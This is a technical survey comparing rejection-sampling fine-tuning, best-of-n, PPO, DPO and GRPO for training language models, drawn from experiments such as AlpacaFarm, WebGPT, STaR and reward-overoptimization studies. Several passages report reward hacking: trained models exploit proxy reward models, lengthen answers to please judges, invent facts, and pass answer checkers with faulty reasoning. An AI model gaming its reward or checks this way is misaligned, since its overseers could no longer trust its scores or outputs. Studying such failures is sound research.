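Selection can only promote answers the model has produced. If a correct answer has probability $p$ on each draw, $n$ draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Sixteen draws all miss it 44% of the time when $p = 0.05$, and even 64 draws all miss it 94% of the time when $p = 0.001$. A developer needs about $3/p$ draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. The same arithmetic applies to variety. B is missing from eight draws 43% of the time, so even a perfect filter often has no example of it to keep.

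One round of best-of-$n$ can make no answer more than $n$ times as likely, however accurate the judge is. Sriraman and Block prove that if a good policy makes some answers $M$ times as likely as the base model does, matching it can take on the order of $M$ samples even when the scores are perfect.

Reinforcement learning is also limited by coverage. The exponential tilt multiplies each answer's original probability, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero, and a policy gradient learns only from answers that someone has sampled. Davis and Recht say that if neither the model nor the engineer can generate a correct answer, no refinement of the algorithm will make progress. GRPO and expert iteration do have the advantage of sampling again as the model improves, so an answer that is rare at first can become more likely with each round once it has appeared.

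Otherwise the missing answer has to come from elsewhere. People can write it, as the InstructGPT contractors did, or a stronger model can supply it for SFT or for a DPO pair. Another option is to reveal the correct result to the model, as STaR does. The one-prompt formulas also leave out the effect of training on other prompts. Because all prompts share the same parameters, practice on problems the model can already solve may sometimes enable it to answer a harder one correctly.

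## Experiments scored by human preference

The formulas in the previous section describe what each method aims for, but a trained model can fall well short of it. To measure performance in practice, researchers usually report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed rival's. The most informative experiments use the same starting model and the same comparisons for every method, so neither can explain a difference in win rate. Most of these experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and use models that are weak by current standards. In many of them, a language model judges the answers in place of people.

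### AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared training methods using human judgments for both the training labels and the final evaluation. They first fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions with target answers. The resulting SFT model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and crowdworkers picked the better one. Each method in the table below started from this SFT model and learned from these 10,000 comparisons. Methods that need fresh prompts also used another 20,000 unlabeled instructions. Finally, crowdworkers compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model trained with PPO.

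| Method | Human win rate against Davinci003 | Average answer length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% | 683 after 40 steps, 624 after 80 |
| Best-of-1024 | 50.7% | 565 for best-of-16 |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% | 458 |
| SFT model (the start) | 44.3% | 278 |
| SFT on the preferred answer of each pair | 37.9% | 371 |

The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so PPO's gain of 11 points over the starting model is too large to be explained by chance, while expert iteration's gain of 1.4 points could be chance. Expert iteration ran for only one round here, which makes it the same as rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the best of 16 answers per prompt.

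Dubois and colleagues hired 16 of 34 applicants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of answers, choosing those who agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. They paid 25 cents per pair. The training comparisons cost about $3,000, and evaluating each model cost another $242. The labels were noisy, with a single crowdworker agreeing with the majority vote of three others 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, reached 65% agreement and cost $12 per thousand comparisons, compared with $300 for human annotators. Simulated and human feedback ranked the models in almost the same order, so the paper's simulated results provide some evidence where human results are missing.

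### Why copying best-of-16 gained so little

Best-of-$n$ and expert iteration used the same reward model, but expert iteration, which fine-tunes on the winning samples, improved less. With human labels and judges, best-of-$n$ gained 6.4 points and expert iteration only 1.4. With simulated labels and judges, the gains were 8.3 and 5.2 points. The gap appears both times, though its size is uncertain. Dubois and colleagues suggested that more complex algorithms such as PPO may be needed, but they didn't test what caused the gap.

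Part of the explanation is probably that best-of-$n$ uses the reward model to score drafts for every new question. If three of 16 drafts get a fact right, it may select one of them. A fine-tuned model answers without that scoring and has only what carried over from training on other prompts. The traits that carry over most easily are those that winning answers share whatever the question, such as length. The figures in the table fit this account. The fine-tuned model moved 63% of the way from the SFT model to best-of-16 in length, but about a fifth of the way in win rate.

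The SFT loss may have made the problem worse, since it tends to spread probability too widely when a model can't match its targets exactly, as it did in the BOND experiments. PPO scored fresh answers throughout training and made the bad ones less likely. It also reached its best results in under two hours, while sampling 16 answers for each of 20,000 prompts took about four hours on one eight-GPU machine.

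### The better of two answers is a weak target

SFT on the preferred answer of each pair left the model 6.4 points below where it started. Even perfect imitation of these answers could have improved it only a little. By the $n/(n+1)$ rule, a model that perfectly imitates the better of two answers beats the starting model 67% of the time, compared with 94% for the best of 16. If noisy labels identify the truly better answer only two times in three, the 67% falls to 56%.

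That explains a small gain but not a loss. One possible cause of the loss is sampling temperature. The SFT model generated the pairs at temperature 1.0 but answered at 0.7 at test time, which makes unlikely words rarer. The new model was therefore trained to imitate the better of two fairly erratic answers, then compared with the SFT model's steadier ones. Nobody has checked this explanation.

DPO did much better with pairs of the same kind. Under simulated labels and judges, it reached a win rate of 46.8%, level with PPO, against 36.6% for SFT on the preferred answers. Neither method has a separate reward model or samples new answers, so the ten-point gap must come from the loss function, and the main difference is that DPO also uses the rejected answers. This result is evidence against Dubois and colleagues' own suggestion that a learned reward model may be an important ingredient, although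 no human judged the DPO model.

The paper that introduced DPO included a similar baseline, in which a model already trained to summarize Reddit posts was fine-tuned on the summaries people had preferred. This brought no significant improvement. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO won against human-written summaries about 61% of the time and PPO won 57% of the time. In a separate test, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

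### WebGPT and selection at answer time

An older result, from *WebGPT*, is often taken as a victory for rejection sampling. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to research questions from Reddit in a text-based web browser and write answers with references. They first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then had people compare pairs of answers and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons.

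With the largest version (175 billion parameters), the team sampled 64 answers per question from the imitation model and returned the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred this answer to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a model trained with PPO against the same kind of reward model only 58% of the time, and combining PPO with selection improved little on selection alone.

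Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons:

- Sixty-four attempts use far more computing per question than one.
- Web searches are unpredictable. A system that makes many attempts can visit many more sites and judge afterwards which visits were useful.
- Most of the reward model's training data came from the imitation model and from best-of-$n$, so its scores may have been less reliable on the answers PPO produced.
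- PPO needs tuning and selection doesn't.

They add that PPO makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves fewer distinct answers to select from. They also found that carefully tuning the imitation model, including its temperature, removed much of PPO's initial lead over it.

All of this selection happened at answer time. Nobody fine-tuned a model on the 64-way winners, so the 68% does not measure rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and the first two reasons would no longer apply to a model trained that way. Judging by AlpacaFarm, such a model might well have kept only a fraction of the gain. Even with selection, 68% is modest, because answers chosen by a scorer that ranked them exactly as the evaluators did would have won about 98% of the time.

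### Copying and contrast with the same reward model

Later experiments come closer to isolating the training step. In *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024), a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. One version ran SFT on the top answer, and another ran DPO with that answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring answer as the loser. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for their statistical rejection sampling method, RSO, using a much smaller model. *Back to Basics* (2024) compared RAFT with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that measures each answer's reward against the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. All three papers used language models as judges.

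| Experiment | Prompts | SFT on the top answer | Training that also uses losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-DPO | Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues | 60.2% | 72.5% |
| RS-DPO | WebGPT questions | 68.2% | 69.2% |
| RSO | Reddit summaries | 53.8% | 69.0% |
| RSO | Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues | 25.0% | 39.6% |
| Back to Basics, two answers per prompt | Average of three settings | 56.1% | 61.3% |
| Back to Basics, four answers per prompt | Average of three settings | 59.5% | 61.9% |

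The opponents differ between studies, so scores can be compared only within a row. In every row, the method that also learns from losing answers scores higher, by one to 15 points. In *Back to Basics* (2024), this advantage halves when the number of samples rises from two to four, as one would expect if fine-tuning on the best answer does worse partly because the best of a small group isn't very good.

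Khaki and colleagues attribute the poor results of SFT on the top answer to the 15 answers it discards and to SFT's tendency to overfit. On the dialogue prompts, the method scored exactly the same as the model it started from, but on the WebGPT questions it gained eight points. Their explanation doesn't account for why SFT would overfit on one set of prompts and not the other. They used only 300 test questions, with standard errors near 2.7 points, so some of the difference between the two results may be noise.

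In the RSO comparison, DPO scored 24.0% on the dialogues when trained on a fixed set of human comparisons between answers written by other models. This was no better than copying the top answer, which scored 25.0%. DPO's score rose to 39.6% only when the starting model wrote the answers and the reward model labelled them, so losing answers helped there only when they were the model's own. On Reddit summaries, DPO did nearly as well with the fixed comparisons as with the model's own answers, scoring 67.7%.

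RSO, which chooses the answers for its pairs by statistical rejection sampling, added another one to three points. Liu and colleagues also asked people to choose among outputs from three versions of DPO-style training. On Reddit summaries, people picked RSO 48% of the time, training on the fixed human comparisons 21%, and training on plain samples from the starting model 10%. The language-model judge ranked the last two in the opposite order. The human test didn't include SFT on the top answer, so only model judges measured the 15-point gaps in the table.

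Even so, PPO did not reliably beat rejection sampling. It led by nine points on the RS-DPO dialogues but trailed by three on the WebGPT questions. When Khaki and colleagues switched to a reward model trained on more data, PPO trailed by one. In *Back to Basics*, RAFT with four samples averaged about 17 points more than PPO. PPO's answers in one of that paper's tests were about a quarter as long as RAFT's, so the PPO run may have gone badly. The experiments suggest that losing answers contain useful information but that PPO is an unreliable way to extract it.

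Newer results don't settle how the methods rank either. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared plain SFT, DPO and training on a reward score, starting from two open models that already followed instructions. Win rates are measured against the starting model and exclude ties.

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Reward score | 72.4% | 68.4% |
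| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then reward score | 73.8% | 75.9% |

SFT beat the other single-stage methods on Qwen but did not improve Gemma. This is evidence about SFT in general more than about copying the best of several samples, but it is also evidence against the claim that imitation always does worse than preference training. DPO helped only after SFT, and each model's best result in the table came from using the two kinds of training in sequence. Dropping ties also makes a method look better or worse by an unknown amount. For Qwen trained with DPO alone, 344 of 800 comparisons were ties.

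### How far a reward model can be trusted

When best-of-$n$ and PPO use the same reward model, its errors can affect both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly this happens with each method. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the true quality of the answers. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this model, then optimized a language model against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

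With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. The gain from best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

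For best-of-$n$, this decline is slow as $n$ increases, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If the peak came at 32 samples, the gain would not disappear until roughly 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on at most 1,000 samples, then ran best-of-60,000 and found that the curve still matched the results.

PPO moved much further from the starting model than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to judge which method over-optimizes more, since a model can change in many ways that don't affect reward. When they plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score instead, the two methods looked alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in the reward model's score to achieve the same true improvement, but it later reached a higher peak. PPO's higher peak in this setup matches the order of the two methods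 in AlpacaFarm.

The KL penalty, though prominent in the standard objective, only stopped the model earlier along the same curve and did not raise the curve. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. More comparisons and larger reward models did raise the curve, but reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

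In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gain a reward model could support grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the pure form of that law, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by only 40%. The law fitted best-of-$n$ and the exponential tilt, the ideal target of preference training, about equally well, so the reward model's data limited both methods in the same way. Aouad and colleagues reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model to produce better ones, so the experiment doesn't measure any gain lost in training itself.

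Performance peaks earlier with real human labels. In AlpacaFarm, best-of-$n$ sampling performed best with $n$ around 16, and PPO performed best after 40 to 80 of 390 steps. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, performance did not decline over the same range. When Dubois and colleagues randomly flipped simulated labels, performance declined with 25% flipped but not with 17.5%. They think disagreement among human labelers, and inconsistency within each, explains much of the over-optimization in their human data. If so, a developer with noisy comparisons would waste effort by drawing hundreds of answers per prompt, whichever training method comes next.

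Leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in GPT-4-judged win rates for DPO and related methods, and the reinforcement learning curve above fitted those win rates well. The problem also occurs in recent models. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO raised the reward of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model from 36.7 at step 150 to 45.2 at step 450, while the model's performance on an outside benchmark got worse.

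### Length, style and error rates

In AlpacaFarm, people preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time and answers containing lists 69% of the time. Every training method made answers longer. The paper's main text gives the length of PPO's answers as 637 tokens, but the appendix shows that the unit is characters, so the answers are about a hundred words long.

Length alone can't explain the win rates, since SFT on preferred answers made the model's answers a third longer but lowered its win rate. Length can still reverse a ranking. Crowdworkers rated the seven-billion-parameter PPO model above ChatGPT, with win rates of 55.1% and 52.9%, but Dubois and colleagues had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and its answers averaged 333 characters. On AlpacaEval, a related benchmark with a language model as judge, ChatGPT without that limit won 89% of the time and the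 PPO model won 44%.

Researchers now often report a length-controlled win rate. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), a logistic regression separates the effect of length from the effect of quality, and the reported figure is the win rate it predicts for answers of equal length. The correction can change results substantially. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, GRPO cut the average answer length from 3,147 to 1,756. Its raw win rate rose only from 69.4% to 72.2%, but its length-controlled rate rose from 59.4% to 77.1%. The correction can also lower a model's score. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) attributes the poor AlpacaEval score of a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences to this correction, since its answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained on a different preference signal. If readers found the extra length useful, the correction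 understated the model's quality.

Suppose two models each make errors in 30% of their answers, independently. A judge always prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, and picks the longer answer 62% of the time when both are right or both are wrong. If the first model always writes more, it wins 57% of comparisons without being more accurate. If its answers were the same length as the other model's, it would have to reduce its error rate from 30% to 16% to get the same score. Even a perfect correction for length would leave a score that mixes correctness with tone, formatting and completeness.

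Human judges also miss errors. Nakano and colleagues gave their judges references to check answers against, but found that subtle fabrications were still hard to spot. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers had no references. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model replied in one sentence that the German people did. The PPO model trained on human preferences wrote a full paragraph of history that wrongly described Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, as the city's mayor. Dubois and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether training had made the answers more faithful or knowledgeable.

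## Experiments scored by a correctness checker

In mathematics and programming, a checker lets researchers count errors directly and train two methods on the same right-or-wrong labels. One method imitates only the correct answers, while the other, such as GRPO, learns from both correct and incorrect ones. No one ranks the answers by overall preference in these experiments, so better results from GRPO would not show that human rankings reduce errors.

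### Copying correct answers

The practice grew out of a few papers from 2022 and 2023. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, reason through grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They kept the solutions that ended in the right number, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process. Accuracy on new problems reached 10.7%, compared with 5.8% when they trained GPT-J to give the number without reasoning. Without further help, the loop eventually stalls on problems the model never solves. STaR's hints, which reveal the right answer, added nearly four points on a test of common sense but less than one on GSM8K.

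In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K's human-written solutions, then sampled 100 solutions per problem and kept one correct solution for each distinct list of equations. Fine-tuning on these together with the human solutions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. That model had generated an average of 53 correct solutions per problem, but only about five used different equations, and keeping the duplicates brought no clear benefit. The 33-billion-parameter model generated 89 correct solutions per problem, fewer than three of them distinct, and did not improve. Pooling solutions from several models raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 49.3%. The variety of correct solutions in the training set seems to matter more than their number.

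In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied expert iteration to larger models and harder problems, using a method called ReST-EM. They trained Google's PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics and programming exercises. For each problem, they sampled 32 or 64 answers and kept at most ten correct ones, so that easy problems would not dominate the training set. In mathematics, three rounds brought accuracy to 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. In programming, the second round made test results worse, although results on the training problems kept improving. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since they had only 2,342 programming problems to train on, compared with 7,500 in mathematics.

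They also compared training on the model's own solutions with training on human ones, using one solution for each of about 5,000 mathematics problems. The model learned more from its own solutions. These three papers show that copying works, but none compares it with a method that learns from wrong answers.

### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

A checker that reads only the final number will pass a solution that reaches the right number through faulty steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happens. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways and reported two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong final number. The trace error rate is the share of solutions with the right final number in which human annotators found at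 least one wrong step.

Uesato and colleagues used expert iteration for all the reinforcement learning in their paper, so their results compare ways of choosing which answers the model is trained to imitate. In some versions, they chose these answers using a scorer, a second model trained to predict the checker's output. At test time, the model wrote 96 answers to each problem, and the system selected one by majority vote or using the scorer.

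| Training | Selection at test time | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration on answers with the right number | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Expert iteration on answers with the right number | Scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Expert iteration on the scorer's top answers | Scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
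| SFT on human solutions, then expert iteration on the scorer's top answers | Scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two rows have almost the same final-answer error rate, but the model trained on its own checked answers reached correct answers through faulty reasoning far more often. Across all test problems, it did so about 15% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on human solutions. These figures are rough because annotators examined 200 answers per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

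One of the paper's examples shows how such an answer gets into the training set. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly works out six masks a day, then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", multiplies by two and answers 12. The checker accepts the whole text because the final number is right, and SFT then trains the model on the meaningless sentence too.

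The sampling method affects how many correct answers with faulty reasoning pass the checker. When Zelikman and colleagues raised the temperature to find more correct answers, more of those answers had incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. Random guesses can also pass on multiple-choice questions, and do so 20% of the time on the common-sense test, which has five options per question. In preliminary trials, Singh and colleagues found that giving the model the correct answer as a hint led to many more solutions that were right for the wrong reasons, so they left hints out.

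In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) inserted bad steps into correct solutions, choosing steps from which the model usually went on to a wrong result. Every altered solution still ended in the right number, but a model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had written the originals. In another test, they kept the set of problems fixed and trained on more and more of the model's own correct solutions. Accuracy eventually stopped rising, and on GSM8K it fell.

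GRPO with the same checker has this weakness too, since it also rewards every token of an answer that ends in the right number. Using a better scorer helps more. In the table above, fine-tuning on the scorer's top answers instead of all answers with the right number cut the trace error rate from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though the scorer was trained only on final-answer verdicts. Its step judgments matched human labels 85% of the time and the final-answer verdicts only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model finds it easier to recognize a sound step than to work out the answer. They caution that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to the right number.

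The scorer learned from wrong answers as well as right ones, so wrong answers can be useful even when the language model only imitates selected answers. V-STaR uses this idea. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), it trains a verifier on the incorrect solutions that STaR discards, and it improved accuracy by 4% to 17% on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Some of that gain presumably comes from using the verifier to choose among several answers at test time.

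Copying may also harm a model's calibration, which neither error rate measures. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, and *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as often damaging it.

### One draw of samples against GRPO

Chaudhry's October 2026 experiment directly tested rejection-sampling fine-tuning against GRPO with the same prompts and the same checker. One of the hard counting puzzles was to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even numbers and then the multiples of 8, square them, reverse their digits, and find the median, which is 652.

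Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of puzzles: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of 73. The curated set holds the mixed-difficulty puzzles that the model had solved in one to seven of eight earlier tries, so each was likely to give GRPO both successes and failures to compare. For rejection sampling on each set, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes and kept the best. For GRPO, Chaudhry used a single recipe, taken largely from earlier work. Before training began, Chaudhry registered the main hypotheses and the size of difference that would count as an effect.

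The untrained model solved 67.3% of the 300 test puzzles. The trained models' scores are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

| Training puzzles | Rejection sampling, one round | GRPO | GRPO's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

GRPO's lead over rejection sampling on the curated puzzles has a 95% interval of about 7 to 15 points. GRPO sampled more answers on these puzzles (19,200 against 14,016), but its lead was similar on the easy and mixed puzzles, where both methods sampled the same number. One round of rejection sampling hardly changed the model's accuracy, so GRPO's lead over it is about as large as GRPO's gain over the untrained model.

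Most of GRPO's gain came on the hard third of the test. The untrained model solved 29% of those puzzles, the rejection-sampling models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. A likely reason is that rejection sampling kept few answers to hard puzzles. Of the 7,961 answers kept from the mixed set, 595 were for hard puzzles, or about 18 per hard puzzle, compared with 112 for each of the others. GRPO samples eight answers every time it visits a puzzle, whatever its difficulty, and gives the most weight to rare successes.

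Rejection sampling was 2.7 points less accurate with the curated puzzles than with the full mixed set. Chaudhry had predicted that choosing better puzzles would recover most of GRPO's advantage, since GRPO learns nothing from a puzzle when all eight answers get the same verdict, and its strength might therefore have been picking the informative puzzles. Curating puzzles does not balance the answers, because easier puzzles in the curated set still supply more correct answers than hard ones. Chaudhry says that a cap on answers per puzzle might narrow the gap with GRPO, but did not test one. With ReST-EM's limit of ten answers per puzzle, hard puzzles could have supplied up to about 30% of the mixed training set instead of 7%.

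Chaudhry also ran three rounds of rejection sampling on the curated puzzles, drawing new answers from the latest model in the second and third. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, which recovers 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The other 7.7 points could come from anything else that differed: learning from failures, refreshing the samples 300 times instead of three, a higher learning rate, or the extra samples. The 3.2-point gain is also uncertain, because running the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points.

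Two control runs replaced the correctness reward in GRPO. On the counting puzzles, a random reward lowered accuracy to 47.7%, and a reward for stating any final answer, right or wrong, gave 63.7%. The gain on these puzzles therefore depends on rewarding correctness. Gains on GSM8K, Chaudhry's secondary test, may not require a correctness reward. The model rewarded for stating any answer scored 93.2% there, compared with 92.9% for GRPO on the curated puzzles, 91.5% for rejection sampling and 88.0% for the untrained model. Small gains on an easy benchmark can come from tidier formatting alone. Lambert recommends a similar control for rejection sampling, fine-tuning on randomly picked answers to see whether the selected ones do any better. Chaudhry did not run this control.

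GRPO mainly made the model more reliable. At temperature 1.0, a single attempt succeeded 42.5% of the time before training, 51.2% after rejection sampling on the curated puzzles, and 76.3% after GRPO. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, the untrained model solved 98.0% at least once and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. GRPO therefore did not let the model solve more puzzles than before, but the test could hardly have detected an expansion of the model's abilities, because the untrained model failed to solve only about two of the 100 puzzles.

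Chaudhry tested one small model on one synthetic task, with three seeds per method, and trained only a small set of added parameters, not the whole model. GRPO's answers were longer and more often hit the length limit, which counted as an error. On the main test, its lead on the curated puzzles would still be 7.8 points under the least favourable assumption about the answers that hit the limit. On a separate set of harder puzzles, the lead shrank to 3.0 points, with an interval that includes zero, but 35% of GRPO's answers hit the limit. When Chaudhry doubled the limit, the lead grew to 11.5 points.

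### Fresh samples narrow the gap

Xiong and colleagues had found almost no gap a year earlier. They trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each round, for both copying and GRPO, they took 1,024 problems and sampled four new answers to each from the current model. The figures below are average accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks at temperature 1.0.

| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
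|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Copying correct answers (RAFT) | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT with clipped updates (RAFT++) | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| DPO in rounds | Yes | 48.8% | – |
| Policy gradient with rewards of ±1 | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

The model takes several training steps on each batch, so by the later steps it differs slightly from the model that generated the answers. RAFT++ weights each token by how much its probability has changed since the answer was generated, and clips the update as PPO does. With Qwen, these changes closed 3.8 points of the four-point gap between plain copying and GRPO, so most of the apparent benefit of wrong answers came from how the update was made. Weighting without clipping did worse than plain copying. Xiong and colleagues report one figure per method, without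 error ranges, so the remaining 0.2-point gap between RAFT++ and GRPO is weak evidence of a real difference.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds, once its answers had become less varied, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues then raised the upper clipping limit for Llama, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in each round. With this change, answers stayed more varied and later results improved. Training on wrong answers helps preserve variety, but raising the clipping limit can also do this.

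The two studies measured accuracy differently, but this does not explain the difference between their results. Chaudhry's main figures come from choosing the model's most likely token at each step, while Xiong and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0. At that temperature, Chaudhry's gap on the curated puzzles is 25 points, and the three-round version recovers 29% of it.

A better explanation is that Chaudhry's one-round models trained several times on the same answers, all written by the starting model, rather than on fresh samples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compared three methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters: fine-tuning on correct answers sampled once from the starting model, fine-tuning on correct answers sampled afresh during training, and GRPO. The two kinds of fine-tuning did about equally well early in training, but fresh samples gained a clear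 advantage as the model moved away from its starting point. GRPO did better still, but it used scores from a reward model trained on the checker's verdicts, while fine-tuning used the verdicts themselves, so the methods differed in scoring as well as training.

The number of training problems may matter as much. Chaudhry used at most 100, which makes it easy to memorize a few solutions, and ReST-EM's programming results got worse in the second round with a training set of over 2,000 problems. Chaudhry did not run the obvious experiment of copying with fresh samples at every step on the same puzzles, and says the puzzle results do not contradict those of Xiong and colleagues.

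Ignoring prompts with no correct answer gives GRPO most of its lead over the ±1 method, but it cannot explain why GRPO beats copying, which ignores them too. GRPO also skips prompts where every answer is correct, and its selection changes as the model learns, which a fixed curated set cannot reproduce. On Chaudhry's mixed puzzles, the share of groups with identical verdicts rose from under 30% early in training to over 60% at the end. Filtering may still help in other settings. Chaudhry cites work on image tasks by Lu and colleagues (2026), in which SFT on examples filtered by difficulty could beat GRPO on unfamiliar data, though those SFT models learned from true labels rather than their own sampled reasoning.

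Poor tuning probably doesn't explain why rejection sampling lost, since it was the only method Chaudhry tuned. But the search covered learning rates and numbers of passes, and left out a cap on answers per prompt, clipping, and frequent resampling, all of which helped elsewhere.

### What wrong answers add

A wrong solution is most useful for training when something identifies where it went wrong. Setlur and colleagues studied this by training seven-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini. They measured each method's benefit by how many more problems plain SFT would need to reach the same accuracy. Adding up to four of the model's own correct solutions per problem improved accuracy as much as doubling the number of problems. Part of the benefit came from using the model's own solutions, since even one per problem worked better than one from GPT-4 or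 Gemini.

They then tried DPO with a correct solution as the winner and a wrong one as the loser. It did no better than SFT, and adjusting $\beta$ did not fully prevent a loss of accuracy. DPO also came last among the trained Qwen models in Xiong and colleagues' comparison. In experiments scored by preference, by contrast, DPO usually beat copying the top answer. DPO on whole answers lowers the probability of the correct steps in a wrong solution along with that of the mistake.

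Setlur and colleagues' remedy was to locate the mistake. Let $Q_i$ be the chance of reaching the right result from the first $i$ steps of a solution. They estimated it by having the model continue from that point several times and checking the results. The value of step $i$, called its advantage, is the change it makes:

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

Suppose the chance of success is 60% after the first step, 55% after the second and 5% after the third. The third step has an advantage of −50 points, so the solution failed there. The method cuts off the wrong solution after that step and uses the shortened text as the rejected answer in a DPO pair. Training on these pairs worked as well as SFT would have with eight times as many problems.

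The eightfold figure refers only to the number of problems, not to computation. Estimating $Q_i$ requires extra continuations from every step of every wrong solution, each judged by the checker. The step-by-step method therefore uses far more verdicts than copying does, and some of its advantage may come from them. The verdicts require no human labour, however, so using more computation to reduce the number of problems is attractive wherever problems are scarce and the checker takes little computation to run.

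The same reasoning may settle a disagreement about prompts that the model always gets wrong. These prompts did harm in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, but *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that they can improve a model's reasoning and argues that GRPO should not discard them. The method uses a second model to judge the individual steps, so some wrong answers earn more reward than others, whereas checking only the final answer would score them all the same.

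Final verdicts alone can still be enough for training when the sampled answers to a prompt include both right and wrong ones. Chaudhry cites a 2025 experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which penalizing wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, often matched GRPO. Rewarding only right answers improved accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

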